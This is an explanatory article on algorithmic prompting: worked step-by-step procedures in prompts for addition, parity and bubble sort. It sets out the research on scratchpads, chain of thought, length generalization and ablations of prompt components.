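# Algorithmic prompting: giving a language model a fully specified step-by-step procedure in its prompt

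## Prompts, worked steps and the test of longer inputs

Algorithmic prompting gets a large language model to carry out an exact procedure, such as long addition, by including a few solved problems in the prompt. Each solution includes every intermediate value and the rule that produces it, so that only one next step fits at any point. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* and tested it on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a task on lists of bits called parity. They used a version of OpenAI's Codex without changing the model itself.

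### Text as working memory

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Each new token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Producing each token takes one pass through the network, which has a fixed number of layers.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of language models' trouble with arithmetic to having to give the answer at once, which leaves a model no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. When adding two numbers, for example, the model must write the leftmost digit first, but that digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

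Nye and colleagues let the model write intermediate results before its answer. The model can draw on any earlier token when it chooses the next one, so it does not have to keep a written value in its internal state. They also expected harder problems to get more steps, and therefore more computation. Finally, they expected that writing each value as a definite digit would stop small internal errors from building up. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such text as a persistent working memory. This memory is limited by the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, which was 8,000 tokens for the Codex model that Zhou and colleagues used.

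Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the extra tokens help merely by giving the network more time to compute. On grade-school word problems, they had models write a row of dots before the answer, which allows extra computation but leaves nothing useful to read back. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all, and it was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. At least for the models of 2022, then, the extra text helped only when it contained reasoning and came before the answer.

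### Five prompts for one sum

Putting solved problems in a prompt relies on in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe this as giving the model an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and having it complete further cases simply by predicting what comes next. In-context learning leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further.

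"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with a prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and for addition the second is a serious possibility. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, still lists several competing accounts of what happens, including Bayesian inference and a kind of gradient descent.

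Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of writing the prompt, and the sum 128 + 367 from their own examples shows the differences. Done by hand, it starts at the right: 8 + 7 makes 15, so one writes 5 and passes a 1 to the next column. That 1 is the carry. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 with nothing to carry, the last gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the answer is 495. (The samples below are shortened and lightly adapted.)

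A **few-shot prompt** gives questions and answers with no explanation, and then the new question:

```
128 + 367 = 495
9980 + 29 = 10009
```

A **chain-of-thought prompt** adds reasoning in ordinary, loosely specified prose or equations:

```
Let's think step by step.
128 + 367 = 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67
The answer is 495.
```

Nothing here explains why 367 splits into 300 and 67, or how to split a longer number. Wei and colleagues wrote their chains of thought by hand. For their comparison, Zhou and colleagues had a model generate the chains by prompting it with the "step by step" phrase.

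The **scratchpad** has a fixed layout for intermediate values. Each line holds the digits still to add, the answer so far and the carry:

```
128 + 367 |    | carry 0
12 + 36   | 5  | carry 1
1 + 3     | 95 | carry 0
```

An **instruction-only prompt** does the reverse. It states the rules and works no example:

```
Line the numbers up on the right and add column by column, moving left.
If a column comes to more than 9, add 1 to the next column.
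```

The **algorithmic prompt** works the example and states the rule at each step. Its first step looks roughly like this:

```
Digits [1,2,8] and [3,6,7], carry 0. The last digits are 8 and 7.
8+7+0=15. The remainder of 15 after dividing by 10 is 5, so the answer so far is [5].
(15-5)/10=1, so the next carry is 1.
```

Zhou and colleagues point out that the scratchpad leaves the carry rule unspecified, although it looks complete to anyone who already knows how to add. In 128 + 367, the carries from right to left are 1, 0 and 0. These values fit "carry when the sum passes 9", but they also fit "carry in the first column only" and "carry when one digit is even and the other odd". A person discards the last two rules without noticing them, but a model must already be biased towards the right one, and Zhou and colleagues did not think one could count on that. The 2026 survey makes the more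 general point that scratchpads preserve the state (the values one step passes to the next) without constraining or checking the move between states. An algorithmic prompt states the constraint in words but still does not check each move.

Zhou and colleagues also graded the five types, with up to three stars for each of several features. For explanation in natural language, chain of thought gets three stars, the scratchpad none and the algorithmic prompt two. For intermediate computations, chain of thought gets one star, the scratchpad two and the algorithmic prompt three. In a later account for general readers, *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, Zhou and Sedghi (2023) name two things that set the algorithmic prompt apart: the model solves the task by writing the steps of an algorithm, and the prompt explains each step in enough detail to leave no room for misreading,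 though this is a demanding goal.

### Why researchers test on longer inputs

A model that gets 128 + 367 right may have carried out the addition, or it may have memorized that sum, or many like it, from its training text. Longer numbers help distinguish the two. The rule for adding a column is the same in every column, so a system that applies it correctly needs only more steps for a longer sum. Memorized sums are less help with longer numbers, because adding a digit to each number multiplies the possible sums by about a hundred.

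Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied length generalization, their term for this ability to go from short instances of a problem to longer ones. They think of length as the number of successive changes to a starting state. One of their two tasks was parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The list [0,1,1,0,1] has three ones, so its parity is odd. In the simple procedure for finding parity, a running value starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 at every one in the list, read from left to right. For this list the running value goes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means odd.

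Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA, a Google language model, on lists of exactly 30 bits that contained between 10 and 20 ones, then tested it on lists with anywhere from 1 to 30 ones. It was right every time when the number of ones was within the training range, but did no better on average than a coin toss outside it. They infer that the network had learned a shortcut of counting all the ones at once and matching the count to an answer, which fails for counts absent from its training data. Using a larger model did not fix the general problem. Four models, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, were trained on lists of 10 to 21 bits and showed much the same failure on lists of other lengths.

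*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats failure on longer inputs as a sign that the model never learned the underlying algorithm. That is a reasonable reading, but failure on this test is less informative than success. High accuracy on inputs several times longer than the examples is hard to explain by memorization. A model can also fail while applying the right rule if it makes occasional errors, since longer inputs give it more chances to make them.

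Separating these causes requires looking at the individual steps, as Anil and colleagues did. LaMDA models fine-tuned to write a scratchpad for parity made mistakes even in the early steps when the list was longer than those in training, although they did well on the same steps in shorter lists. Accumulated slips cannot explain these early mistakes. When the fine-tuning also included worked examples in the prompt, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant throughout the run, as would be expected from occasional slips.

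For a prompted model, "longer" means longer than the examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues count a question as out-of-distribution if its answer has more digits than any answer shown. Their addition prompt has three examples with answers of up to five digits, and they test on answers of up to 19 digits, where the context window begins to run out. Codex's training text almost certainly included six-digit sums, so questions that are out-of-distribution for the prompt are not necessarily new to the model.

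### From scratchpads to algorithmic prompts

Algorithmic prompts developed from less than a year of work. In December 2021 Nye and colleagues mainly trained models on scratchpads. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models trained on bare answers failed completely at the longer sums, while those trained with the scratchpad improved steadily as they got larger. In a side experiment, they put four worked examples in the prompt of a 137-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

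In January 2022 Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning steps entirely into the prompt. One of their tests was equivalent to parity. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The examples in the prompt involved two people, and the harder questions involved three or four. Models failed on the harder questions when the examples gave only questions and answers. When the examples included chains of thought, accuracy on those questions rose with model size, though it stayed below the accuracy for two people.

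Anil and colleagues extended the same coin-flip puzzle to 20 flips in July. Wei and colleagues' examples count the flips and then check whether the total is odd, whereas Anil and colleagues had the model record the state of the coin after each person, which is the sequential procedure. Prompting with a scratchpad, without fine-tuning, brought what they call a dramatic improvement on longer problems, and they thought it notable that a prompt could teach something that fine-tuning had not. In their summary, however, they rate performance on longer inputs as "nontrivial", a grade below near-perfect.

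Zhou and colleagues, writing in November, judged the same results more harshly, saying that parity was still "far from solved". Behnam Neyshabur co-wrote both papers, and the two verdicts do not really conflict. The prompted scratchpad was a large improvement over fine-tuning, but it still did poorly for a procedure that a child can run without error. Zhou and colleagues suspected that existing prompts left the model too free in how it interpreted them. They reasoned that the model would follow more specific examples more closely, and they reported large gains on longer inputs from prompts built on that idea.

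### Following the steps and using them

Accuracy alone cannot confirm that explanation, because it does not separate adherence from faithfulness. Adherence is how closely the steps a model writes match those the prompt prescribes, and faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps produce the answer.

Either adherence or faithfulness can fail without the other failing. Suppose the prompt teaches column-by-column addition and the model, given 128 + 367, rewrites it as 428 + 67 and works out 495 from there. Adherence fails because the model didn't use the prescribed method, but the steps it wrote did produce the answer. Now suppose the model writes every prescribed line, with digits and carries in order, but the final 495 comes from a memorized sum. The model has followed the method perfectly, but the steps aren't faithful because it would still write 495 if a carry in the text were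 changed.

Lapses in adherence are easy to find. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a flag in the prompt to call for the addition algorithm within word problems, but only 86% of the flagged outputs contained it. Faithfulness is much harder to observe, and a correct answer is weak evidence for it. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. They also cautioned that how to fully describe the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

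*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The two are easy to confuse here because a neat record of long addition looks very convincing. A reader can check adherence by comparing the output with the prompt line by line, but can't check faithfulness this way. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers still measure faithfulness indirectly, using methods that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

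## How an addition prompt fixes every step

The carries in a worked sum can fit several rules, as in the earlier example of 128 + 367. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 182 + 376, where the carries from right to left are 0, 1, 0. These carries fit the true rule, but they also fit "carry in the second column" and "carry when one digit is even and the other odd", since 8 and 7 are the only such pair.

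More examples rule out some of the wrong rules. In 128 + 367, the first sum in the addition prompt, the carry comes from the first column, so "carry in the second column" fails. The even-and-odd rule still fits, because the digits in that column are again 8 and 7. The prompt's other two sums, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, rule it out, since 0 + 9 and 2 + 5 carry nothing. But at least one absurd rule fits all three sums, which is to carry only when a column's total is a multiple of five. The column totals are 15, 9 and 4 in the first sum, 9, 10, 10 and 10 in the second, and 7, 4, 9 and 7 in the third, and only the 15 and the 10s produce a carry.

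A wrong rule can also produce a right answer. Every column of 628 + 795 pairs an even digit with an odd one, so the even-and-odd rule carries each time and gives the correct answer, 1423. The multiple-of-five rule never carries on this sum and gives 313.

Zhou and colleagues fix this by writing out the calculation that produces each carry. For a column total of 15, the prompt contains (15-5)/10=1, which subtracts the digit just written from the total and divides by 10. For a total of 13, the calculation is (13-3)/10=1, so the model doesn't have to guess whether 13 produces a carry. Zhou and Sedghi think such equations help the model focus on the relevant details. Each equation is still only an example, and a reader could take the first to mean "always subtract 5" until the next column shows (9-9)/10=0. But few wrong readings fit both the arithmetic and the carries.

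### The addition prompt from start to finish

The prompt consists of the three solved sums, all in one format. Here is that format applied to 628 + 795, a sum the prompt does not contain, with some of the wording shortened or changed:

```
FN=[6,2,8] has 3 digits. SN=[7,9,5] has 3 digits. The maximum is 3.
Each step removes the last digit of FN and the last digit of SN.
```

FN=[6,2,8], length 3. SN=[7,9,5], length 3.
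Last digits: FN[3]=8, SN[3]=5. Carry: C[3]=0.
8+5+0=13, 13>10, 13%10=3. Length of A is 1. A=[3].
(13-3)/10=1, so C[2]=1.

FN=[6,2], length 2. SN=[7,9], length 2.
Last digits: FN[2]=2, SN[2]=9. Carry: C[2]=1.
2+9+1=12, 12>10, 12%10=2. Length of A is 2. A=[2,3].
(12-2)/10=1, so C[1]=1.

FN=[6], length 1. SN=[7], length 1.
Last digits: FN[1]=6, SN[1]=7. Carry: C[1]=1.
6+7+1=14, 14>10, 14%10=4. Length of A is 3. A=[4,2,3].
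(14-4)/10=1, so C[0]=1.

No digits are left, but C[0]=1. Length of A is 4. A=[1,4,2,3].
The process is complete. The final answer is [1,4,2,3].
```

FN and SN are the first and second numbers, C is the carry and A is the answer so far. The percent sign stands for the remainder after division, so 13%10 is 3.

The opening lines turn each number into a list of separate digits and count them. GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does not split a number digit by digit, as Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) point out in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*. Without the list, a number such as 628 may reach the model as a single token, with no separate 8 to add.

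Each step then copies out the remaining digits and takes the last one from each list. The number in square brackets is a label for the column, not the digit's position in the list. In the prompt's second sum, 9980 + 29, the final 9 of 29 is labelled SN[4], although SN contains only two digits. A model looking for the fourth item of [2,9] would find nothing, but the digit it needs is always at the end of the list.

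The column sum comes next, with the carry always in third position, and two calculations then split the total into a digit and a new carry. The comparison 13>10 doesn't affect the result. The same two calculations apply in columns that don't carry, where the prompt has lines such as 9<10, 9%10=9, so the model doesn't need separate procedures for carrying and not carrying. The model then puts the new digit at the front of A and stores the new carry under the next column's label.

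Together, Zhou and colleagues' three sums cover the special cases. In one sum the numbers are equally long, in another the first is longer, and in the third the second is longer. When a number runs out of digits, the prompt marks its list as empty and adds 0 in place of the missing digit. In 9980 + 29, a carry also passes through two nines and remains at the end as the first digit of 10009.

The three examples never include the ordinary case of a column with a digit from both numbers, a carry coming in and a carry going out, such as the middle column of 628 + 795. They therefore contain no exact match for 2+9+1, which a model would need if it copied the most similar example but not if it applied the two formulas.

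Copying both lists at every step takes 12 digits for a pair of three-digit numbers and 380 for a pair of 19-digit numbers, not counting the answer and the words. Zhou and colleagues accept the extra length so that each step is easy to carry out.

### The same treatment for parity

Parity needs only one running value, which the prompt calls s. For the list [0,1,1,0,1] the format, again shortened, goes like this:

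```
Start with s=0.
a=[0,1,1,0,1]. First element 0, so b=0. s=s+b=0+0=0.
a=[1,1,0,1].   First element 1, so b=1. s=s+b=0+1=1.
a=[1,0,1].     First element 1, so b=1. s=s+b=1+1=0.
a=[0,1].       First element 0, so b=0. s=s+b=0+0=0.
a=[1].         First element 1, so b=1. s=s+b=0+1=1.
a=[] is empty and s=1, so the parity is 1.
```

As in the addition prompt, the model copies what remains of the list and then uses the item at a fixed end, which here is the front.

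The line 1+1=0 looks strange. It is correct if the plus sign means addition in which only odd and even matter, but the prompt doesn't say so, and the model must have seen 1+1=2 countless times. By the standard of the carry equations, this rule is unexplained. It does less harm than a missing carry rule would, because s and b can each only be 0 or 1. The prompt's first example, [1,1,0,1,0], includes all four possible sums, so the model can look up each one instead of working out a rule for cases it hasn't seen.

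For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also tried the scratchpad format that Anil and colleagues had used for parity. In this format, the answer to [1,1,0,1,0] is the list of running values, [1,0,0,1,1], followed by the parity. To write the fourth value, the model has to find the fourth bit in the question, but nothing in the text marks how far it has got, so it can easily lose its place in a list of 20 zeros and ones.

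### Removing one part at a time

Zhou and colleagues ran several ablations on the addition prompt with Codex, each removing or changing one part of the prompt to see what it contributed. They published most of the results as graphs without exact figures, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

One version of the prompt left out the remainder and the carry equation, going straight from 8+7+0=15 to A=[5] and C[2]=1. It still included all the correct values, but accuracy fell markedly. This is the most direct test of the argument about 182 + 376, and it supports that argument because the model did worse when it had to work out for itself where the carries came from.

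Another version kept the equations but removed the repeated lists. The digits appeared once, at the top, and each step went straight to equations such as FN[2]=2 and SN[2]=6, so the bracketed number became a real position that the model had to find. Accuracy again fell markedly. Zhou and colleagues call fetching an item from a changing position an "uncommon operation", unlike taking one from the same position every time. Strictly, FN[2] is no more ambiguous than "the last digit", but the operation seems to be hard for the model. A prompt writer therefore has to consider whether a model can perform each step as well as whether it can misread it.

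The bare scratchpad did extremely badly as a prompt. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its rigid layout pulls the model away from sums it has memorized but isn't clear enough to give it a rule to use instead. They then made a more detailed scratchpad, which counts the digits and writes out each column in the form 8+7+0=15, A->5, C->1. Accuracy rose substantially, and the model could solve some sums longer than the examples. They also tried separating the digits with commas instead of spaces because they had noticed that Codex handled commas better, though they don't explain why it did.

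Length alone did not explain the advantage of an algorithmic prompt, at least on a mixed set of additions and subtractions. Zhou and colleagues added plain questions and answers to a few-shot prompt until it had as many tokens as the algorithmic one, but it performed no better than it had with six examples.

Akyürek and Akyürek analyzed the parts of a scratchpad for addition in June 2022, five months before Zhou and colleagues' paper. They also used Codex, with three worked examples in each prompt and 100 test sums for each number of digits.

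| Part of the scratchpad | Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digit to write and digit to carry, at each step | Removed | Large fall |
| Answer digits collected in reverse before the final answer | Removed | Fall |
| A mark such as (c=1) on the carry inside a column sum | Removed | Fall at every length, including the longest |
| "Starting from the rightmost column" | Removed | Noticeable fall |
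| "I am a perfect calculator" | Replaced with "I am a robot" | Little or none |

In a column written as 1+8+9, nothing shows which number is the carry, so the model has to infer it. Zhou and colleagues' format avoids this by stating the carry by name just before the sum and always adding it last.

Every change that mattered removed a value the model needed or a sign of where a value belonged. Flattering the model had no effect. Akyürek and Akyürek also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples, and this failed. Each point is based on 100 sums, so chance alone can easily move a result by five percentage points. The smaller effects, such as that of the phrase about the rightmost column, are therefore less certain than the large ones.

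Akyürek and Akyürek also varied the format of the numbers, which is a useful check on the approach. When the digits had no separators, plain questions and answers worked better than the scratchpad. With separators between the digits, the plain prompt failed completely and the scratchpad helped a great deal, though its accuracy stayed below that of the plain prompt on ordinary numbers. Codex evidently had a way of adding that depended on the familiar format. Akyürek and Akyürek doubt that it added digit by digit, given how the tokenizer splits numbers. The result fits well with Zhou and colleagues' idea that a rigid layout draws the model away from memorized sums. However, both groups used Codex at around the same time, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

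### What the model brings to the words

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the English in the prompt contributes. They first cut nearly all of it, so that "Length of FN is 3" became Len(FN)=3 and the maximum number of digits became MaxLen=3. Accuracy fell slightly but clearly. When they replaced Len and Max with the meaningless strings VBZ and UXO, accuracy fell further. Finally, they used Str and Min, which name other operations in programming, and reported a significant drop.

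All these versions had the same numbers in the same places. Anyone who reads VBZ(FN)=3 beside [1,2,8] and then VBZ(FN)=2 beside [1,2] can work out that VBZ counts the digits. If the model took its definitions only from the prompt, changing the names would not affect its performance. The drop in performance with VBZ therefore shows that Codex used what it had learned about Len and Max in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text.

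The labels Str and Min replace familiar names with ones that already mean something else. In common programming languages, str turns a value into text and min picks the smaller of two values. Labelling the larger digit count "Min" is harmless in 128 + 367, where both numbers have three digits, but wrong in the prompt's other two sums, where the numbers differ in length. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model relies on pretraining to interpret the instructions. It also relies on the prompt, since wrong arithmetic in every worked step ruins its answers.

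An algorithmic prompt can leave just one possible next step only if the reader already knows what its words and symbols mean. The addition prompt doesn't define "last", "empty" or the percent sign, or state that 8 and 7 make 15. It combines operations the model can already perform into a procedure. It therefore helps to call each operation by its usual name.

Zhou and colleagues give only the overall accuracy for the version with misleading words, so the model may have followed the false meanings or may just have got confused. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out that a fall in accuracy does not reveal how names affect a model's interpretation, and that one has to check whether the outputs move in the direction the names suggest. For the addition prompt, that would mean looking for answers that stop when the shorter number runs out,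 as "Min" suggests.

More recent research on code has found similar trouble. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example of a misleading name, a function called compute_max that adds up its inputs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares how people and language models understand code, and reports that misleading names lead models to make more high-confidence errors. It traces these errors to the renamed parts of the code rather than to the program's structure, which the renaming leaves unchanged. So the weakness persisted after Codex, although reading a program is a different task from carrying out the steps in a prompt.

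### Markers for keeping place

Copying the remaining digits is one way to keep a model from losing its place, and numbering the items is another. Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022), in *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, placed extra symbols, which they call markup tokens, among the items of a sequence to show position and count.

Their main test was SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model must turn into lists of actions. "Jump twice and walk twice" becomes JUMP JUMP WALK WALK. In the marked version the answer is JUMP 1 JUMP 2 || WALK 1 WALK 2, where the numbers count repetitions and the bars close each part. The prompt had nine examples with up to 22 actions, and Bueno and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 400 commands that required between 24 and 48. They compared prompts with a written explanation (a rationale), with markers, and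 with both:

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.5% |
| Markers only | 22.5% |
| Answer with markers first, explanation afterwards | 30.0% |
| Explanation first, then answer with markers | 95.2% |

Without markers, the model often explained the command correctly but then lost count and repeated an action endlessly. With markers, once the model has written JUMP 7, the next item depends only on that number, much as the next column in the addition prompt depends only on the lists just copied. Explanations and markers helped far more together than their separate results would suggest. The explanation also had to come before the answer, as Wei and colleagues found for chains of thought.

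Bueno and colleagues used the same approach for addition. Given five examples of up to five digits, GPT-3 got 73% of 400 sums with 4- to 14-digit answers right, and around 60% of the longest. They regard the need for markers as a weakness in how current models represent position. A program inserts the markers into each question and strips them from the answer, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' prompt the model writes its own column labels.

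### Telling a model the rule or leaving it to guess

Ambiguity would be a minor problem if models were good at guessing the intended rule from a few examples. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested this with rules that a model is unlikely to have memorized. Each hidden rule is a tiny program, written in a language with five instructions, that moves along a row of bits and flips some of them. The model sees up to eight inputs with their outputs and must give the output for a new input. Because the programs are short, Ozelim and Zenil could list every one up to a fixed length and, assuming that shorter programs are more likely, calculate how far the examples narrow down the answer.

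That calculation gives the right answer 98% of the time after four examples and every time after five. The models averaged 62% after eight examples, although the best reached 92%. Among wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output in the examples, and the share rose to 70% once the model had seen all eight. Almost half of the wrong answers had the wrong length.

Additional examples also sometimes made models fail tasks they had previously got right. This happened about once for every two tasks they gained, and 24% of the tasks that a model solved at some point ended up wrong after the eighth example. A system that had found the rule should keep following it, since every new example agrees with it.

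Ozelim and Zenil warn that faulty reasoning may not explain the whole gap. They told the models that one fixed program produced the examples, but they didn't describe its language or mention that short programs were more likely. A model with different expectations about programs could reasonably guess differently. This caveat applies more to the comparison with their ideal calculation than to the copied outputs or the tasks that models solved and later failed.

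Other studies report mixed results. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) includes variants of parity among its tasks and finds that models with around 30 billion parameters, given examples in the prompt, improve occasionally but do not generalize consistently. Its own method, in which a model searches for an explicit rule that a computer can execute, was right every time on 10 of 13 tasks when used with tools. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learn logical rules for classifying objects about as well as people do, but cautions that high accuracy doesn't prove they found the same rules. How well models infer a rule from examples seems to depend heavily on the kind of rule, and exact procedures such as parity are among the hard cases.

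The opposite approach is to state the rule and give no examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a description can replace. They studied linear regression, where the task is to find d unknown coefficients from noisy examples. A description estimates every coefficient with precision c, where a higher c means a more specific description. If little else is known about the task, the prediction error with the description alone is d/c. The error after t examples without the description is d/(t - d - 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with five coefficients and a precision of 100, the description replaces about 106 examples.

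A description is worth far less if it might belong to a different task. With a one-in-ten chance of that, it is worth fewer than five examples, no matter how specific it is, because nothing shows whether it applies. Examples can confirm that it does, so after 100 of them the same description is worth another 83.5 examples. Regression with noise is very different from exact addition, but the result suggests one reason to put a rule and worked examples in the same prompt.

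Nguyen and colleagues then gave language models such descriptions and stated each one's precision and reliability in the prompt. When the models had to answer without reasoning, all of them used a highly specific description far less than they should have. With reasoning enabled, most came close to the ideal.

Something similar may have held back Zhou and colleagues' instruction-only prompt, which lost accuracy as the answers grew longer. The prompt gives the carry rule as a general algebraic formula, of which (15-5)/10=1 is one instance, and it covers the case where one number runs out of digits. But it includes no worked example, and its answer format has room only for the two numbers and their total, so Codex had no steps of its own to read back. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two gaps.

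## Loops, written state and stopping rules

Long addition takes one step per column, so the addition prompt can count the digits at the start and stop when both lists are empty. In many other procedures, the number of steps isn't known in advance. Sorting a list by swapping neighbours, for example, may take one pass or several, depending on the order of the numbers, so the procedure must include a check after each pass for whether to continue. Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) wrote prompts for such procedures in *GPT Is Becoming a Turing Machine*.

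"GPT Is Becoming a Turing Machine: Here Are Some Ways to Program It" introduces a method called Iteration by Regimenting Self-Attention. A language model uses self-attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Regimenting self-attention means laying out the text, or hiding some of it, so that the model draws on the right tokens. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and in this method the model's own text serves as the tape.

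### Sorting 2, 3, 1, 5

One of their prompts consists of a single worked example of bubble sort. This procedure goes through a list from left to right, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. It repeats the whole pass until a pass makes no swaps. The question is how many swaps the list needs. For 2, 3, 1, 5 the run goes roughly like this, with the wording changed and some lines left out:

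```
Start: a=[2 3 1 5], swaps=0

New pass. Set flag=false.
State: a=[2 3 1 5], swaps=0, flag=false
Pair 2 3. Is 2<3? Yes, so leave the state as it is.
State: a=[2 3 1 5], swaps=0, flag=false
Pair 3 1. Is 3<1? No, so swap them, add 1 to swaps, set flag=true.
State: a=[2 1 3 5], swaps=1, flag=true
Pair 3 5. Is 3<5? Yes, so leave the state as it is.
State: a=[2 1 3 5], swaps=1, flag=true
The flag is true, so make another pass.

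Start a new pass and set flag=false.
State: a=[2 1 3 5], swaps=1, flag=false
Compare the pair 2 1. Is 2<1? No, so swap them, add 1 to swaps, and set flag=true.
State: a=[1 2 3 5], swaps=2, flag=true
(The pairs 2 3 and 3 5 change nothing.)
The flag is true, so make another pass.

New pass. Set flag=false.
(No pair changes anything.)
State: a=[1 2 3 5], swaps=2, flag=false
The flag is false, so stop.

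Number of swaps: 2
END
```

The model rewrites the state after every comparison, even when nothing has changed. The most recent state line therefore always contains the current list, and the model never has to reconstruct it from earlier swaps. When the model writes a changed list, the text already contains the outcome of the comparison and the instruction to swap.

With the flag, the model can decide whether to stop by reading one value instead of checking whether the whole list is in order. If a pass makes no swaps, every number is smaller than its right-hand neighbour, so the list must be sorted. But if the model fails to reset the flag at the start of a pass, it will never stop, and if it fails to set the flag after a swap, it may stop before the list is sorted.

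A correct run always ends, because each swap puts one pair of numbers in the right order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. In 2, 3, 1, 5 the only pairs out of order are 2 and 1, and 3 and 1, so the count is 2. The length of a run depends on the list. An already sorted list of four numbers needs one pass and three comparisons, while 4, 3, 2, 1 needs four passes and twelve comparisons. The example in the prompt has three passes, so a model that only copied the number of passes would often stop too soon or too late. But the example includes both outcomes of the comparison and both outcomes of the flag test, so it shows the model every kind of decision it will face.

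A language model keeps adding tokens until it produces a special end token or an outside limit cuts it off, so meeting the procedure's stopping condition doesn't by itself end the output. After solving one problem, the model may well make up another. An end marker closes the run and gives the program that calls the model a fixed string to look for.

### Fragments of different runs

A full trace uses a lot of space to show the same few operations again and again. Jojic and colleagues' first variant drops the complete example and gives the model fragments of traces from different inputs, each showing one change of state. For bubble sort, two such fragments might look like this:

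```
State: a=[5 8 3 9], swaps=0, flag=false
Pair 8 3. Is 8<3? No, so swap them, add 1 to swaps, set flag=true.
State: a=[5 3 8 9], swaps=1, flag=true

State: a=[1 6 7 8], swaps=3, flag=false
That was the last pair. The flag is false, so stop.
```

Each fragment shows only part of a run. The model has to find the fragment that resembles its current state, make the same kind of change and write the new state, then repeat the process with a fragment that resembles that state. Jojic and colleagues report that prompts made of such fragments can trigger a whole procedure without containing one complete example.

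Fragments let the prompt writer choose how often each situation appears. The trace for 2, 3, 1, 5 contains seven comparisons that change nothing, two swaps and one decision to stop, while a set of fragments can show stopping as often as swapping. But the state must then include everything that determines the next move, because the prompt contains no full run to show the model the order of events.

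### Hiding the old working

A strict, repetitive layout helps the model continue in the right format, but it also fills the text with nearly identical lines. By the third pass of the example, the text contains several versions of the list, and the model can use an old one when only the latest is valid. After a long series of lines ending in "leave the state as it is", the model also becomes likely to repeat those words even where the numbers require a swap.

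The second variant prevents the model from attending to parts of what it has written, so that the next step depends on the latest state. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, describe a program that deletes the model's working after each iteration and keeps only the final state. The next iteration starts from only the prompt and that state, which also keeps a long run from filling the context window.

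Deletion removes outdated values that the model might otherwise copy, but it can also hide mistakes. If the model writes a wrong list into the state, the comparison that would have exposed the error is deleted, and later steps will treat the list as correct. The method also relies on ordinary software to recognise the end of an iteration and cut the text in the right place, so a score obtained this way reflects the performance of the model and the program together.

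### Results with the models of 2023

Jojic and colleagues ran their main experiments on code-davinci-002, a model from the same Codex family that Zhou and colleagues had used. Three of their tasks show the size of the gains. In the first, the model checks whether every bracket in a string has a match. In the second, it works out the order of five objects from clues. In the third, it finds the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings, which is the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ABCB and BDCB, that subsequence is BCB, so the answer is 3.

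| Task | Questions in the test set | Guessing | Baseline | With the iteration method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 1,000 | 50% | 57.8% | 96% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 500 | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| Longest common subsequence, up to six letters | 100 | 44% | 7% | 93% |

The baselines for the bracket and subsequence tasks come from GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. On the subsequence task, GPT-3 did far worse than guessing, so the prompt gave it no usable method.

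The usual algorithm for this third task uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller versions of it. Each cell holds the answer for the first few letters of one string and the first few of the other. If the last letters of those two parts match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left. For two six-letter strings, one loop inside another fills in 36 cells. A wrong value in an early cell can spread to many later ones.

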